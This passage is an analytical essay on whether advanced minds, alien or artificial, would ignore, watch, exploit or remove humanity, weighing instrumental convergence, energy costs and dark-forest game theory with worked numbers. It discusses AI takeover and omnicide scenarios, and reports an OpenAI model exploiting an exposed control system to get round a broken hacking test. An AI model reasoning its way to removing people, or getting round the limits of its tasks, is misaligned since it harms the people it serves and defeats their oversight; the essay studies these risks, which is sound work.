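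Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that when a choice does both, no general measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives one only five times in six. An agent that wants a single outcome prefers the boost, which gives it that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time.

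Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little need to choose between vetoes and boosts, so most goals favour taking such power unless doing so has serious drawbacks or the alternative is already very good. He thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world of many strong rivals. So the exception might apply to a superintelligence on Earth, which could have a chance at power over the whole planet, but not to an old civilisation with equals elsewhere in the galaxy.

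Other critics question Bostrom's concepts. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts.

A mind with lasting goals will probably take easy steps to stay alive, learn useful things and keep its options open. We have more reason to expect self-protection from very old alien civilisations, because one that took no care to survive would probably have died out sooner. But Thorstad is right that wanting some power is different from wanting enough to ruin everyone else. Most people want money, for example, but very few rob banks to get it. To predict that a mind would destroy us, we need to know what it would gain and what effort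 and risk the attempt would involve.

### What attention is worth

The same reasoning applies to a decision about whether to look at us at all. Attention uses energy, equipment and computing time that a mind could spend on something else. It is worth paying for if the mind might learn something that changes what it does. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information:

value of information = E[max U after learning] − max E[U without learning]

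E stands for an average weighted by probability, U for utility, and "max" for the best available act. The formula is how well the agent expects to do if it can learn something before choosing, minus how well it expects to do if it must choose now. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned, the value is zero.

Free information normally can't have negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done anyway. Tarsney gives this reason, which goes back to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good.

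Gallow describes an exception. Someone who can predict Sia perfectly gives her 100 paperclips if they foresee that she will later hand one back. If she hears the prediction before deciding, she will have no reason to hand one back, so she can expect to have received nothing. On one standard theory of rational choice, she would give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing it, and end up with 9. But this requires someone who can predict the mind reliably, which a much weaker civilisation could hardly do.

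Information usually takes effort to gather, and no mind can process all of it at once. The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention, in which an agent has to allocate limited attention. Such an agent looks most carefully where a mistake would do it the most harm and where looking is likely to prevent the mistake. It can reasonably stay ignorant about everything else. For example, a shopper may spend a week comparing houses but no time comparing brands of salt.

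Whether an advanced mind considered us worth its attention would depend on how much a mistake about us could hinder its goals, and on the resources it would need to avoid that mistake. An intelligent mind could therefore overlook us, and a mind that studied us closely might still not respect us.

### Ignore, watch or remove

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a mind cares only about its own resources and sees a 0.001 chance that we will become dangerous, in which case it would lose 0.01 of those resources. Removing us now would use 10⁻⁸ of its resources, or one part in a hundred million. Watching us for as long as necessary would use 10⁻⁹, or one part in a billion, and the mind could then remove us only if we became dangerous.

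If the mind ignores us, its expected loss is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, of its resources. Removing us takes 10⁻⁸. Perfect watching takes 10⁻⁹ plus a one in a thousand chance of having to remove us, which comes to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. On a budget of $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, ignoring us would cost $1 billion on average, removing us $1 million, and watching us about $101,000, so the mind should watch us.

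But watching is better than removal only if the mind misses fewer than about 0.09 percent of dangerous cases, or 9 in every 10,000. Each missed case exposes it to the full loss, so missing a fraction m of them adds about 10⁻⁵ × m to its expected loss. A mind that caught only 99 percent of dangerous cases would do better to remove us at once.

The ranking also changes with the other numbers:

| What changes | Ignore | Watch | Remove | Cheapest |
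|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | Watch |
| The chance of danger falls to one in a billion | 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | Ignore |
| The cost of watching rises to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | Remove |
| The watcher misses 1 percent of dangerous cases | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | Remove |
| The cost of removal falls to 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Remove |

The last row is the least comforting, because the easier we are to remove, the less reason such a mind has to find out whether it needs to. In the original case, perfect information is worth just under 10⁻⁸, because it only saves the mind from an unnecessary removal.

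Ignoring us becomes the best choice once the chance of danger falls below about one in ten million. A billion-year-old civilisation might well be that confident, but it would need evidence, which could come from watching many young civilisations fail to become dangerous or from observing us. Lane argues that a very long-lived civilisation might treat a risk a million years away much as we treat one a century away, so our present weakness might not reassure it.

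The example leaves out what else the mind would lose by removing us. Its loss would be greater if we were useful to it, if it cared about us, or if an attack would expose it to others. Once the total loss from removing us exceeded 10⁻⁵, even ignoring us would be better. The example also leaves out that we might fear the mind and act first.

The risks to a superintelligence on Earth would change once people could no longer switch it off. Until then, it would face a high chance of losing nearly everything, and an attempt to remove people might fail.

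### Are we beneath notice?

Schneider's question about crossing the universe to meet an ant suggests that an advanced mind would have better things to do. This is persuasive partly because human attention is scarce. Each of us has one brain, which gets tired and can't follow many things at once, so we have to ignore nearly everything.

An artificial mind need not share these limits. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) points out that artificial systems can be much easier to duplicate than brains, and that information can pass between them more easily. Such a mind could have a copy of itself, or a much simpler program, look at us without turning away from its main interests.

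A rough calculation suggests that an advanced mind could watch everyone on Earth with a tiny fraction of its energy. Carlsmith estimates that a human brain uses about 20 watts. If a separate watcher for each of 8 billion people used the same power, the total would be 160 billion watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a mind that captured all of it would need less than one part in a thousand trillion for the watchers. For an early superintelligence, 160 billion watts would be a large demand, roughly a twentieth of the electricity the world now generates, so it would do better to concentrate on the few people who could interfere with it.

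A distant civilisation would also have to get its watchers here. Lane suggests that it could send small probes that build copies of themselves from local materials, so it would not have to supply the resources for each one. But if watching each planetary system took 10⁻⁹ of its resources, as in the example, watching 100 billion of them would take 100 times what it has. To cover that many, it would have to look quickly at many and carefully at only a few. We could be beneath notice in the sense that our system was never chosen for a careful look.

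The gap in ability makes us less likely to matter to an advanced mind, but it also lets that mind check on us more easily. Attention doesn't require admiration or a desire for company. People monitor viruses, which have no minds, because a mistake about a virus can do great harm.

Even if watching us takes few resources, a mind might not want to contact us. A biologist who leaves a hidden camera in a forest to watch deer does not want to talk to them and would rather they did not notice. The mind's attention need not be kind, either. In the example, it watches us only so that it can remove us at the right moment.

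### Five reasons to attend

There are five things about us that could make attention worth its price: materials, danger, information, trade and concern.

A mind that wanted only materials would need to pay the least attention to us as people. To take the Earth's metal or the energy falling on the planet, it would need to know where these were and whether anyone could defend them. Lane thinks a distant civilisation could meet its material needs more easily at home, while a superintelligence built here would start out surrounded by our materials.

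To judge whether we are dangerous, a mind would have to understand our intentions and our technology, and keep checking as both change. How much attention this deserves depends heavily on small probabilities, as the table shows, so a slight change in its estimates could lead a mind to a very different decision about us.

A mind might also want information for its own sake or for use elsewhere. Lane expects a distant civilisation to seek mainly information from other stars, because it is so much easier to move than matter. Such a mind's attention could last as long as we kept producing something new.

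To trade with us rather than just observe us, the mind must be able to make us an offer and have some reason to prefer our cooperation to taking what it wants.

Concern for us is the hardest of the five to predict. Survival, resources and information are useful for many final goals, so we can argue about them without knowing what a mind wants. Whether a mind cares even slightly what happens to us depends on its particular goals, and we can't use instrumental convergence to estimate how common such caring goals are.

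## Would they want our bodies, our planet or our sunlight?

Of the five reasons an advanced mind might attend to us, wanting our materials is the easiest to check, because the energy in an object does not depend on who wants it. Stone modelled the question about "convenient biofuel" on *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and live off their body heat. Simple physics rules this out, but the possibility that an advanced mind would want our planet or sunlight is harder to dismiss.

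### Humans as fuel

Anyone using human bodies as a power source would have to feed them. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, put an average person's food at 8.4 million joules a day, or about 100 watts. Almost all of this energy leaves the body as heat, so even a perfect system for capturing it could recover no more energy than the food supplied.

A real farm would recover far less, because a body is barely warmer than the room around it. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the standard formula for the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work:

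η = 1 − T_C / T_H

T_H is the temperature of the heat source and T_C that of the surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). For a body at 310 kelvin in a room at 293, the limit is about 5.5 percent, so each person would supply at most 5 or 6 watts from 100 watts of food. If the machines burned the food in a generator that was 40 percent efficient, they would get 40 watts without needing the people. In the film, the machines feed the dead to the living, but this recovers very little because a body holds only about as much energy as a person eats in a month. The machines also have "a form of fusion", which would be a better power source on its own.

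The machines could instead burn all human bodies once as fuel. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which humans account for 0.06 billion. At 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, the figure given by Schramski and colleagues, burning all human bodies would release about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, and burning all living matter would release about 2 × 10²². The Sun emits 3.86 × 10²⁶ joules every second, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*, and Balbi and Lingam put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, or about 6.5 × 10²⁰ joules.

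| Store of energy | Joules | Time it would supply the world at the 2022 rate | Time the Sun takes to emit as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Just over a day | 5 billionths of a second |
| All living matter | 2 × 10²² | About 30 years | 50 millionths of a second |
| Recoverable fossil fuels | Up to 4 × 10²² | Up to 60 years | 100 millionths of a second |
| A year of sunlight reaching Earth | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | About 8,500 years | 14 thousandths of a second |

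Bar-On and colleagues think their estimate of the total amount of living matter could be wrong by a factor of 1.7, but burning even the higher amount would release less energy than the Sun emits in a tenth of a millisecond. Humans make up only about one part in 9,000 of living matter, and termites contain nearly as much carbon as we do. A machine that wanted living things for fuel would mainly burn plants, which hold about four fifths of the total.

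The biosphere would matter more to a superintelligence in its first years, when it still depended on today's power stations. Living matter holds thirty years of the world's energy supply, but it is wet and thinly spread. Coal, oil and gas may hold twice as much, and people have already built the mines and wells.

### Why an indifferent agent might take both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent agent would harvest the Sun, and the biosphere too if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. He doesn't think it matters that the Sun holds far more energy, because the agent need not choose between them, just as someone who finds a $100 note and a $1 coin on the pavement can pick up both.

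Soares thinks even a small gain could be worth having. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that developed faster could get to more of them. He also recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he had not checked this for years. The figure is too high for average land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that 470 billion tonnes of the biosphere's carbon is on land, which works out at about 110 million joules per square metre. Sunlight brings a global average of about 29 million joules per square metre a day, so the ratio is nearer four, though higher in a dense forest. The whole biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 30 hours.

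Some parts of the biosphere would pass Soares's test more easily than others. Tree trunks probably would, because they stand in the open and burn well. Most bacteria live deep underground or beneath the sea floor, and drilling for them would probably use more energy than they would provide. A human body holds about as much energy as eight litres of petrol, but drying it out would use some of that energy, and so would catching people who run away or fight back.

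An agent that started with few machines would also have to choose how to use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can spend a day either collecting wood that yields 10 units of energy and takes 1 to gather, or installing solar panels that will yield 1,000. The wood passes Soares's test, but the robot should install the panels. The agent would collect the wood once it had robots to spare, and by then the wood would be an even smaller part of its energy supply. So the argument shows that an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the biosphere, but not that burning it would be a priority. In his comment on the post, Christiano called the energy gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable while an AI built up its industry.

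### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar argument about sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output. It would have to leave a hole in the sphere to keep Earth lit.

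We can work out the size of the hole by comparing Earth's disc with a sphere as wide as its orbit:

share of sunlight = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With an Earth radius R of 6.4 million metres and a distance d of 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He argues that the size of a fortune is no reason to expect its owner to spend even a tiny part of it on something the owner does not want, not that Arnault never gives money away.

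He adds that a superintelligence that wanted to keep us alive would not need a large solar system to do it. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whether we would survive therefore depends on what the agent wants, and we can infer little about it from the size of the solar system. There is a separate dispute about how weak a wish to spare us could be and still make a difference.

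Arnault's bill may be higher than $77, because Earth moves and collectors closer to the Sun would keep crossing the line between the two. A permanent gap along Earth's whole path would take up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, raising the bill to about $7 million. The builder could avoid most of this increase by turning each collector aside as it passed, but would have to keep doing so for as long as it wanted Earth lit.

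Yudkowsky gives two reasons why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. The simpler one is that companies wouldn't stop at a modest AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count that as a failure and build another. Even if there were many modest AIs, the most ambitious one would determine how much sunlight was left. The second reason is that training produces AI with many different wants, and at least one would probably be open-ended, so more energy would always help the AI satisfy it a little better.

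As evidence that training makes AI persistent, he cites o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. During a hacking test, the server it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but persisting until a task is finished, in this case finding a single answer, is different from wanting ever more of something.

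Lane doubts that an advanced civilisation would want ever more energy. He expects its needs to fall as it makes its machines smaller and lighter and replaces physical goods with virtual ones, and he thinks its population would be stable. This is plausible for a civilisation that wants to live safely and comfortably, but it does not apply to a mind that wants as many paperclips as possible. Better technology would let such a mind make more paperclips from each joule, but it would still want as many as possible. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires a mind with at least one open-ended want, which could be weak as long as no other want conflicted with it.

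### Would Earth freeze or cook?

If an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere, Earth could go dark but stay fairly warm, although Soares wrote that the biosphere would freeze over. Unless the AI stored the captured energy or beamed it elsewhere, nearly all of it would end up as heat, which the collectors would have to radiate away as infrared light. Plants can't live on infrared, so the food chain would still collapse. Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind, since he wrote of leaving Earth some light "not transformed to infrared".

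A swarm of solar panels around the Sun could also make Earth too hot. Business Today reports an estimate by Ian Marius Peters, a solar energy researcher, that a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would raise global temperatures by 140 degrees, enough to vaporise the oceans. A hole that let sunlight through to Earth would not prevent this heating. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Peters found that life on Earth could continue only if the structure extended beyond Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would capture 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees.

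Even this partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. A builder would have to take whole worlds apart to get it. Mercury is an obvious place to start because it is small and close to the Sun, but it is mostly iron and might not hold enough silicon. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take roughly 2 × 10³² joules, or about a week of the Sun's entire output, compared with little more than an hour for Mercury. An agent would have reason to leave Earth until later, but one that already controlled the Sun's output would have ample energy to dismantle it.

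### Harm as a by-product

An AI's industry could make Earth unlivable long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. Christiano thought this danger was more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere.

Waste heat is the by-product that cleaner technology can do least about. Whatever the source of energy, nearly everything that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam estimate that human activity now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, a small fraction of the warming effect of greenhouse gases. They model the rise in temperature as

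ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, A the share of sunlight Earth reflects (about 0.3), and T₀ the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin. At today's level of waste heat, the formula gives a rise of about a hundredth of a degree. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, the rise would be about 12 degrees after 700 years and 67 degrees after 900. Balbi and Lingam conclude that such growth would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. The model is deliberately simple, but when they compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100, it gave slightly less warming.

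An AI economy might grow much faster than 1 percent a year. At 10 percent, the same formula gives a 12-degree rise after about 73 years. If energy use doubled every year, that rise would take ten years.

How much an AI's energy use would warm Earth depends partly on the source. Fusion reactors on Earth and power beamed down from space would both add new heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the planet anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If panels reflect a tenth of the light that falls on them, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives extra heat equal to about a fifth of the power they collect. An AI could therefore use much more energy from panels than from reactors before Earth became too hot for us.

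An AI might also have its own reasons to limit the heat. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* points out that solar cells work best when they are cool. Computers need cooling too. But many machines can run at temperatures that would kill crops and people, so an AI that kept Earth cool enough for its equipment might still make it too hot for us.

Machines could also take the land we need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five categories. The first covers unintentional killing, and the others cover killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, in that order. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest.

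In their unintentional scenario, robots gradually take over almost all work and become the main producers and consumers. People lose their economic and political influence. In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines also gets worse. Most people eventually starve or die of other side effects.

The energy figures make the change in land use believable. Averaged over the year, a typical hectare of wheat yields about 1.5 kilowatts of food energy, while a hectare of solar panels can yield 50 kilowatts or more of electricity. Machines that run on electricity could outbid people for the land, much as farmers have displaced wild animals. But the scenario also requires people to have lost the power to stop this, since a government that still answered to human voters could protect farmland however much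 the machines offered. The robots do deliberately kill violent protesters "as pests", but most of the deaths come from hunger and would happen without any protest.

The same taxonomy includes a scenario closer to the biofuel idea. In it, AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that no longer needs people, and then harvest the biosphere, humans included, as fuel and as building material for carbon-based machines. Humans would be a poor source of carbon, because the air contains more than 800 billion tonnes of it, over 10,000 times as much as all human bodies. An AI that took its carbon from the air would leave our bodies alone but could starve plants, which need carbon dioxide to grow.

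### The cost of distance

Lane expects aliens to meet their material needs at home because transporting materials from another star would take more resources. They could recycle, mine around their own star, and replace scarce materials with common ones.

Aliens would not come here to take fuel home, because moving it would take more energy than it could supply. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft humans have launched, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover that distance. At that speed, a kilogram of cargo has about four times as much kinetic energy as we could get by burning a kilogram of carbon from living things. At a tenth of the speed of light, the journey would take about 42 years, but the kinetic energy would be about 13 million times what the carbon could supply.

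They could use materials where they found them instead of hauling them away. The self-copying probes that Lane describes, known as von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, could also build other equipment on arrival. A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would carry as much energy as the world now uses in about six hours, and it would need a way to slow down. If it and its descendants then doubled their total mass every year, an invented rate, they would outweigh all the silicon in Peters's partial sphere after 67 years.

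The transport argument rules out aliens who want to carry our resources away, but not aliens who want to use them here. Their interest in doing so would depend on whether their goals are tied to a place. A civilisation that wants a comfortable life around its own star gains little from factories light-years away, but a mind that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, gains as much from a paperclip made here as from one made at home. Hawking's nomads would not have to carry anything home either, since they live on their ships. If many civilisations sent out such ships or probes, we would have to explain why none seem to have arrived.

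Even machines that had reached the solar system would have little reason to begin with Earth. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 63 million joules, which is more than the energy released by burning a kilogram of carbon from living matter. Lifting material off a small asteroid takes almost no energy. Weather and people might also interfere with work on Earth. But visitors could block Earth's sunlight without landing here if they built collectors around the Sun from asteroids and other planets.

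### Earth as a site

The remaining case for the resource view rests mostly on location. A superintelligence built on Earth would value the planet because its first computers, power stations and factories would be here. Christiano suggested that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might be too impatient to delay colonising space. In either case people would be in the way, as a wood is in the way of a new road.

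Earth's location would still have some value to an AI that no longer needed the planet. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is eight light-minutes from Earth and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that wanted that mass or energy would probably build on a large scale in our part of space before building elsewhere.

Aliens whose goals are tied to their own star would have no such reason to come. Those who sent self-replicating probes might want the solar system as one site among many, and Earth would be a small, fairly awkward part of it. A superintelligence built here would compete with us most fiercely for land and power at the start, when it had nowhere else to build and people might still be able to stop it. Moving its industry into space would relieve the pressure on land, but its solar collectors there could still block our sunlight or overheat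 the planet.

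## Would they see us as a danger to be removed?

An advanced mind that wanted nothing on Earth might still destroy us because it feared we could later attack it. The best-known argument for expecting such first strikes between civilisations comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Liu compares the universe to a forest where every civilisation is an armed hunter moving silently between the trees. A hunter who finds another shoots him, because there is no safe way to learn whether he is friendly.

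### The premises

Liu assumes that every civilisation puts its own survival first. He also assumes that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they will eventually compete for it. Under these two assumptions, a civilisation has little reason to attack strangers it may not meet for a million years.

The next premise is that nobody can verify a stranger's intentions. If we sent a greeting to a civilisation 50 light-years away, we would wait a century for the answer, and a treacherous civilisation could send the same answer as a friendly one. Even two peaceful civilisations would have trouble, because each would have to wonder whether the other mistrusted it and might attack out of fear.

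The last premise is that technology can advance greatly while a signal is travelling. Humans went from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66 years. A civilisation that sees a primitive neighbour 100 light-years away is seeing it as it was a century ago, and a strike launched now would take at least another century to arrive. The civilisation therefore can't assume its neighbour is harmless because it looks weak. Liu concludes that a civilisation should destroy any other it finds and stay hidden so that nobody does the same to it.

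*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case of this last premise. For a civilisation living on ships that travel very close to the speed of light, less than an hour would pass on board for every year in the rest of the galaxy. Two centuries of industrial progress on a nearby planet would take at most a little over a week of ship time. According to the paper, such travellers would have a strong motive to hide or to strike first. A civilisation that stayed near its own star would have far longer to watch a rival develop.

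### The argument as a game

PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* sets out the argument as a choice between ignoring a newly found civilisation, replying to it and destroying it. Ignoring or replying to it could lead to our own destruction, which counts as an infinite loss, so destroying the other civilisation looks like the best choice. But if any chance of an infinite loss rules out an option, it also rules out attacking, because an attack might fail or reveal the attacker's location. The argument needs finite numbers to show which option is least dangerous.

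Suppose two civilisations have just found each other, and each must choose whether to strike without knowing what the other will do. In this invented example, survival is worth 100 and destruction 0. Striking lowers a civilisation's payoff by 5 and always destroys a target that has held back. If both strike, each has an even chance of destroying the other before it launches, so each expects 50 − 5 = 45.

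A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium here, because a civilisation that expects the other to hold back gets 100 by holding back and 95 by striking. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, since holding back against an attacker brings 0 instead of 45. If q is the chance that the other side will strike, the expected payoffs are

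hold back: 100(1 − q)

strike: 95(1 − q) + 45q

Striking becomes the better choice once q exceeds 10 percent. Neither side wants the other dead, but a modest suspicion is enough to make both attack. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied it to first contact in 2018, using a game that others had applied to the Cold War.

The premise about technology makes the result much worse. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a neighbour left alone will later become powerful and destroy us. Mutual restraint is then worth only 80, while striking a neighbour that holds back is still worth 95. Striking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

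Three changes would make restraint an equilibrium again. The civilisations might learn enough about each other to put the chance of later danger below 5 percent. They might object so strongly to destroying another civilisation that they would count it as a loss of more than 20, instead of 5. Or each might see more than a 15 percent chance that striking would lead to its own destruction; the last row of the table uses 18.5 percent.

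| Situation | Both hold back | You strike, they hold back | You hold back, they strike | Both strike | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later danger | 100 | 95 | 0 | 45 | Hold back if q is below 10 percent |
| 20 percent chance of later danger | 80 | 95 | 0 | 45 | Strike |
| The same danger, and an 18.5 percent chance that a striker is destroyed in return | 80 | 76.5 | 0 | about 36 | Hold back if q is below about 9 percent |

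Mutual striking remains an equilibrium in every row because a strike might land before the other side has launched. But over interstellar distances, both weapons may travel for centuries before either arrives. Destroying the sender would not stop a weapon already in flight, so a civilisation that expected one would gain nothing by striking back. If both strikes were certain to arrive, each side would get −5 by striking and 0 by holding back, so mutual striking would not be an equilibrium.

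### Could an attacker be sure of getting away with it?

Korhonen (2013) argued in *MAD with aliens?* that an attacker could rarely be confident of escaping punishment. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack if both could retaliate. The paper assumes that civilisations weigh risks and benefits, that technology has limits, and that no attack or defence is certain to work. It also assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that peaceful intentions may be impossible to verify, so it accepts much of the dark forest argument.

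Korhonen also accepts that a civilisation confined to one planetary system would have something to fear. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would carry the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Anyone who can send a fast probe to another star can therefore devastate a planet there, and could do so by accident.

The United States faced a similar temptation after the Second World War. In 1954 a study group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to be a serious threat. According to Korhonen, one reason the United States rejected the idea was that some Soviet weapons would have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

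An interstellar attacker would have much worse information than American generals had. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier and need at least another 200 years to reach it. With 100,000 civilisations, the total delay would be almost 900 years. By then the target could have settled other worlds or overtaken the attacker.

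Survivors would also know that they had a deadly enemy. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. Growth at that rate would actually take about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for a civilisation that wants to be safe for millions of years. An attacker could leave machines behind to hunt the survivors, but the attack would then need more resources and be less certain to succeed.

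Korhonen combines these problems in a simple formula:

chance of punishment = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

P₁ is the chance that the attacker has identified all the important targets, P₂ that it hits them hard enough, P₃ that this permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and P₄ that no other civilisation is able and willing to attack it in response. If each chance is 95 percent, the chance of punishment is 18.5 percent, as in the table above. If each is 90 percent, the chance of punishment rises to 34 percent.

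These figures overestimate how often an attacker would suffer a counterattack, because the survivors of an incomplete attack would still have to find out who attacked them, build weapons, decide to use them and succeed. If only half of the failures led to the attacker's destruction, the risk would be about 9 percent, and striking would again be the better choice in the invented game. Korhonen also suggests that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of a civilisation might be enough to deter it, based on the losses that American and Russian planners seem to find unacceptable. But a civilisation that expected total destruction if it did nothing might accept such a loss.

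Deterrence would not protect us from a mind that had nothing to fear. Korhonen replies that such a mind would gain no security by destroying us, and that an ancient hostile civilisation would probably have placed weapons near most stars long ago instead of waiting for us to invent radio. This reply assumes the mind is sure we could never threaten it. If it had the slightest doubt and could remove us with almost no effort, it might do so without checking whether we were a threat.

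There might also be a dangerous period before we can retaliate. Korhonen compares aliens who have noticed us to the United States between 1945 and the first Soviet bomb in 1949. If they detected us by our radio leakage, and we are about to spread into space, they would have to attack this century, with forces already within about 100 light-years. Korhonen considers it fairly safe to send messages, partly because a suspicious civilisation would have to consider that we might be an advanced civilisation imitating a primitive one to find out which of its neighbours were aggressive. Korhonen is more worried about launching interstellar probes, since a civilisation that had been hiding could mistake one for a weapon.

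### What each side believes about the other

In the invented game, q is a given number, but a real civilisation would have to work it out by reasoning about how the other side saw the situation. Kuusela and Roy (2024) built a computer model of this kind of reasoning in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*.

In the model, civilisations occupy random positions on a square. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A civilisation at level 0.5 can observe and attack others within a tenth of the square's width, and one above about 0.96 can reach the whole square. At each step, one civilisation chosen at random may attack, make itself harder to see, or do nothing. Civilisations see only imperfect signs of one another's technology. A civilisation loses 1 point if another destroys it, and smaller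 amounts when it hides or attacks.

In the model, the simplest civilisations that reason at all assume that the others act at random. More sophisticated ones assume that their opponents are of this simpler kind. They decide whether to attack by working out what a neighbour has probably seen, what it believes and what it would do in response.

Kuusela and Roy report that selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Civilisations that preferred not to destroy others could still attack first if they were unsure whether a growing neighbour would threaten them later. Being able to reason about the other side's beliefs was not enough to prevent attacks.

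The model's assumptions strongly favour this result. Attacks take effect instantly at any distance, and a stronger attacker always destroys a weaker target. Kuusela and Roy knew of Korhonen's objections and deliberately studied the case in which those objections do not apply. The civilisations in the model also can't send messages or trade, and the best thing a neighbour can do for them is leave them alone. The drawbacks of attacking are assumed to be mostly moral, so a selfish civilisation loses almost nothing by removing any possible threat. The model shows that fear can produce war among rational civilisations under these conditions, but we don't know whether the conditions resemble the real galaxy.

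Universe Today's *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023) describes the work of the philosopher Steven Firth, who takes a more hopeful view. He thinks communication with aliens is possible, that both sides could gain from it, and that first contact is unlikely to threaten our existence. If he is right, the two sides could at least try to lower each other's suspicions. But a message such as "We are peaceful" gives little reassurance by itself, because a civilisation planning an attack could send it too.

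### Who else might be watching?

Liu's advice to strike first and stay hidden may be impossible to follow, because a strike could reveal to other civilisations where to look. They would learn that somebody nearby destroys strangers. They would then have the same reason to attack the striker as the striker had to attack its victim.

In the preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen earlier analyses of the decision to strike and found that ten assumed everybody knew who all the players were. No real civilisation could know this. The case for striking fails if an unseen civilisation is likely enough to act, and Dam asks how likely that must be.

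Dam considers an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible, with time divided into steps. Suppose that striking its neighbour would give it m more steps on average than some other course if nobody else acted. Striking remains the better choice under every possible belief about the unseen civilisations only if the chance that one of them acts is no more than

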